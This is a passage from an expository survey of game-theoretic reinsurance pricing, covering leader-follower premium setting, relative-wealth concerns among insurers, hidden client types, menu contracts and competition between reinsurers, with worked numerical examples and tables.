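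The claims follow Brownian motions. Insurer i expects claims of β per unit of time, with a shared volatility s from events that hit the whole market and a volatility v of its own. It has exponential utility, but over its final wealth minus θ times the average insurer's final wealth. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the insurer cares about its relative position. Hu and Kong use γ for risk tolerance, the inverse of risk aversion. If γ stays the risk aversion, as before, the share of its claims that an insurer keeps in a market of N insurers is

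α = [ (p − β)/γ + θ s V ] / [ s² + v²(1 − θ/N) ],

or the nearest end of the range if this lies outside 0 to 1. V is the average, over all insurers, of the share kept times the shared volatility. With θ = 0 the formula reduces to the one for a single follower with Brownian losses.

The term θsV makes an insurer keep more risk when the others do. An insurer that has passed on all its claims falls behind the others in every year without a disaster, because it has paid for cover they did not buy. Keeping some of the shared risk protects its relative position. Each insurer's choice affects V, but Hu and Kong prove that there is a single equilibrium for every premium.

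As the premium rises, each insurer goes from ceding all of its risk to ceding part of it, and then to keeping all of it. In one of Hu and Kong's examples, three insurers have a risk aversion of 1, s = 0.7 and v = 0.3.

| | Expected claims β | Concern θ | Starts keeping claims at p = | Keeps all claims from p = | Same, if θ were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
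| Insurer 2 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Insurer 3 | 1.35 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.93 |

Insurer 3 begins to keep claims at a premium of 1.26, even though the reinsurer is still charging less than the claims cost on average, because the insurer's concern with its rivals outweighs this subsidy.

The leader only has to search over p. Below 1.00 every insurer passes on everything, so the leader gains by raising the premium, and from 1.88 upward nobody buys. Between these values, the thresholds in the table divide the range into five intervals. Within each interval the same insurers buy, and the leader's objective is quadratic in p, though in other examples it can also be linear. The leader finds the best premium in each interval and compares the five results. With N insurers there are at most 2N − 1 intervals, whereas checking every way of sorting insurers into the three groups could mean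 3^N cases.

The leader in this example has a risk aversion of 0.2, and its best premium is about 1.60. At that price, insurers 1 and 3 buy nothing and insurer 2 keeps about half of its claims. Chen and Shen's formula gives the same price for insurer 2 alone. If none of the insurers cared about the others, the leader would charge 1.53, all three would buy some cover, and the leader's risk-adjusted profit would be almost twice as large.

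### Two equilibria and the limit of many insurers

The best premiums in two intervals can be equally profitable for the leader. Hu and Kong show this with two insurers that both expect claims of 1, where insurer 1 has θ = 0 and insurer 2 has θ ≈ 0.925. At the lower of the two premiums, 1.184, both buy cover, with insurer 1 keeping 32 per cent of its claims and insurer 2 keeping 82 per cent. At the higher, 1.304, insurer 2 buys nothing and insurer 1 keeps 52 per cent. Insurer 1 is better off at the lower premium.

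As θ for insurer 2 rises past 0.925, the only equilibrium switches from the lower premium to the higher one, so a small change in that insurer's attitude can raise the market price by a tenth. Near this threshold, the leader loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong premium, so an outside observer would find it hard to predict the price even with good estimates.

Hu and Kong also let the number of insurers grow while the total size of the market stays fixed. Each insurer's own losses then average out on the leader's balance sheet, and the leader charges only for shared risk. If all insurers are identical, the equilibrium premium is unique. With expected claims of 1 and the same volatilities and risk aversions as before, their formulas give these results:

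| Concern θ of every insurer | Premium | Share of claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 56% |
| 1 | 1.06 | 68% |

When all insurers care only about relative wealth and keep the same share of a common risk, a shared loss reduces their wealth equally and leaves their relative wealth unchanged. They therefore stop valuing protection against it, and the leader cannot charge much. They keep more of the shared risk even though cover costs only 6 per cent more than expected claims. This could worry a supervisor.

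When insurers differ, the limiting market can also have two equilibria. In one example, most insurers care either very little or a great deal about the others, and premiums of 1.229 and 1.294 are equally good for the leader. Hu and Kong prove that if the best premiums in ever larger markets approach a limit, that limit is a best premium in the infinite market. They do not determine which of the two it would be. In their calculations for markets of up to 50 insurers, the premium could stay near either value, depending on how they drew the insurers' types.

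### When the leader cannot tell its clients apart

Separate prices work only if the leader knows which client it is dealing with. Suppose it charges low-risk clients 2.00 times insurer 1's expected covered loss and high-risk clients 2.67 times insurer 2's, but cannot check a client's type. Insurer 2 then applies as a low-risk client, chooses a limit of 0.67 and pays a premium of 2.04. Its total cost falls from 5.44 to 3.56, and the leader's expected profit from insurer 2 falls from 1.08 to 0.22.

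A leader that cannot observe risk aversion also cannot charge the earlier factors of 2.00 to a follower with γ = 0.5 and 1.67 to one with γ = 0.4, because both would choose 1.67 if they could buy as much cover as they liked at either price. *Optimal Insurance Menu Design under the Expected-Value Premium Principle* (Han and Li, 2026) studies this case for a seller and a buyer that both weigh mean against variance. The seller may offer a different loading for every possible risk aversion, provided that no buyer gains by posing as another type. The best loading turns out to be the same for everyone, and each buyer takes excess-of-loss cover. The leader therefore returns to a common price, which would be 1.82 if half the followers were of each type.

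A leader can do better by tying the price to the amount of cover. It then offers a menu of packages, each with a fixed premium, and lets clients choose among them. The menu must leave each client at least as well off with the package meant for it as with any other package (truth-telling) or with no cover (participation).

For example, suppose the market has three insurers like insurer 1 for every one like insurer 2, and the leader is risk-neutral. If the leader could tell them apart, it would sell each full cover at the most that insurer would pay, which is 4.00 per unit of time for those like insurer 1 and 8.33 for those like insurer 2. It would then earn 11.21 from each group of four. If it cannot tell them apart, every insurer chooses the package at 4.00, and the leader earns 6.88 from each group.

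The best menu of excess-of-loss packages consists of full cover for 4.11 and cover of the part of each claim above 0.21 for 3.59. Insurer 1 is just willing to buy the smaller package and finds full cover too expensive. Insurer 2 is indifferent between the two packages, so we can assume it takes full cover. The leader earns 6.93, which is less than 1 per cent more than it earns with a single package.

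Most of the loss from hidden information therefore remains. Insurer 2 keeps a gain of 4.22, because if the leader raised the price of full cover much, insurer 2 would switch to the smaller package. If there were only two low-risk insurers for each high-risk one, the leader would do better to sell only full cover at 8.33 and lose insurer 1 as a client. Joseph Stiglitz analysed this problem for an insurance monopoly in 1977 and found the same pattern, with high-risk customers insuring fully and low-risk customers getting partial cover or none.

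In the example, the high-risk insurer pays 1.32 times its expected covered loss and the low-risk insurer pays 2.23 times. When the leader knows each insurer's risk, the high-risk insurer pays the higher multiple. Han and Li find the same reversal for a continuous range of hidden risk types. The loading falls as the client's risk rises, because riskier clients would otherwise choose the contracts meant for safer ones. They argue that a seller gains more from learning a client's risk than from learning its risk aversion, because the risk also determines the seller's costs.

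Their result for hidden risk types holds only among excess-of-loss contracts, because the truth-telling condition was too hard to check for general contracts. They also let risk aversion vary with risk. Loadings are highest overall if riskier clients are also more risk-averse, since such clients want cover anyway and the seller can offer smaller discounts.

In 2021, Boonen, Cheung and Zhang studied a Bowley game in which the reinsurer does not know which distortion risk measure the insurer uses. An ambiguity-averse leader could also treat its ignorance as doubt about its model and price against a bad case. Han and Li object that this approach typically produces a single contract, so clients reveal nothing about themselves.

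### Two reinsurers and one insurer

Competition limits the leader's price even if the leader knows everything about its clients. Suppose that insurer 1 can buy its cover from either of two reinsurers, but not from both. Both reinsurers agree with the insurer's loss model. Their risk aversions are 0.1 and 0.2, so a unit of expected loss costs them 1.11 and 1.25 respectively. The less risk-averse reinsurer would charge 2.22 if it had no rival, but its rival would undercut any price above 1.25, so it charges 1.25 or just below and keeps the client. Its profit falls from 0.45 to 0.18 per unit of time, and the insurer's total cost falls from 3.10 to 2.40.

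Zhu, Ghossoub and Boonen (2023), in *Equilibria and Efficiency in a Reinsurance Market*, find the same principle in a richer model with one insurer and any number of reinsurers. All parties use distortion risk measures, and their beliefs about the loss can differ. Each reinsurer sets a price for every layer of the loss. In the equilibria they construct, the lowest price for each layer equals the second-lowest valuation of it among all the parties, including the insurer. The party with the lowest valuation carries the layer and, if it is a reinsurer, earns the difference between that price and its own valuation.

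With a single reinsurer, the insurer's own valuation is the second-lowest for every layer the reinsurer sells, so the insurer gains nothing. Zhu and colleagues prove that adding a reinsurer never makes the insurer worse off. In their numerical example with two reinsurers, the insurer's risk, including the premiums it pays, falls from 2.24 to 2.00, while the reinsurers gain only 0.007 and 0.073.

The equilibria require the insurer to choose the reinsurer with the lowest valuation when several quote the same price. Zhu and colleagues justify this rule as a way to maintain good business relationships. In one of their equilibria, all reinsurers quote the second-lowest valuation, even where this is below their own. A reinsurer that quotes below its own valuation avoids a loss only because the insurer buys that layer from someone else. Zhu and colleagues concede that this may place "too much hope"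 in the insurer's behaviour.

### A second reinsurer in a market with three insurers

Andraos and colleagues extend these equilibria to many insurers in their study of large reinsurance markets. In their example, three insurers each face an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1/3, cut off at 5. They measure risk by the average of their worst 10, 5 and 1 per cent of outcomes respectively. The first reinsurer is risk-neutral, believes the losses have a mean of 0.4 and has extra costs of 15 per cent of what it pays out. Then a second reinsurer enters that believes the mean is 0.5 and has extra costs of 10 per cent.

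| | Risk without reinsurance | Gain with one reinsurer | Gain with two reinsurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Insurer 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Insurer 3 | 1.87 | 0 | 1.32 |
| First reinsurer | – | 2.93 | 0.27 |
| Second reinsurer | – | – | 0.001 |

The total gain barely changes, because the monopolist's contracts were already efficient. The second reinsurer moves about 90 per cent of the monopolist's gain to the insurers but sells almost nothing, since it is the cheapest provider only for the part of each loss between about 0.05 and 0.09. Its prices for the larger layers win no business, but they limit what the first reinsurer can charge. An entrant with a gain of 0.001 would have little reason to stay if entry cost anything, and the monopoly price would return once it left.

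Andraos and colleagues prove their result in two cases, when all reinsurers are risk-neutral and when all the insurers' losses rise and fall together. In both cases, a reinsurer's cost of covering several insurers is the sum of its costs of covering each one. With exponential utility, the costs don't add up this way for shared losses, so a reinsurer could not compete for each client separately. A rival that covered no other insurer against the same storm would have a cost advantage, which gives the insurers another reason to welcome new reinsurers.

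### Rivals that price differently or move at different times

Competing reinsurers may also avoid a direct price war by using different price formulas. In *The optimal reinsurance strategy with price-competition between two reinsurers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023), one reinsurer charges the expected payment plus a loading on its square, and the other charges a fixed markup on the expected payment. The insurer and both reinsurers weigh mean against variance. The insurer buys proportional cover from the first reinsurer and excess-of-loss cover from the second.

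The first reinsurer is cheap for small payments but charges more for each extra unit as the payment grows. The second charges the same for every unit. If the insurer has a risk aversion of 0.5, the loading on the squared payment is 0.25 and the fixed markup is 50 per cent, the insurer and the first reinsurer each pay half of a claim up to a size of 2, and the second reinsurer pays everything above 2. For exponentially distributed claims, Lin and colleagues prove that the reinsurers' competition has a unique equilibrium. Each reinsurer is the better choice for one part of the claim, so neither has to match the other's price exactly.

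Rivals can also set their prices in turn. Dutch health insurers, for example, announce next year's premiums on different days between September and November, so a late mover can see some of its competitors' prices. *Competitive insurance pricing in a duopoly*, by Boonen, Koo and colleagues, studies two insurers with exponential utility that compete for policyholders. Each can disclose its premium early or keep it secret. An insurer that charges a fraction r more than its competitor keeps a proportion exp(−ar) of its customers on average, where a measures how sensitive customers are to price.

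In a simplified version without risk aversion or expenses, suppose that a = 5 and the expected claim per policy is 1. If both insurers set their premiums at the same time, both charge 1.25 and earn 0.25 per existing customer. If one moves first, it charges 1.32, because it knows that the other will respond to a higher price by raising its own. The other charges 1.26. The first mover earns 0.256 and the second 0.326, so both prefer taking turns to moving at once, but each would rather go second. The reinsurer in the original game also profits from committing to a price before its customers act, but here the insurer that commits first earns less than its competitor.
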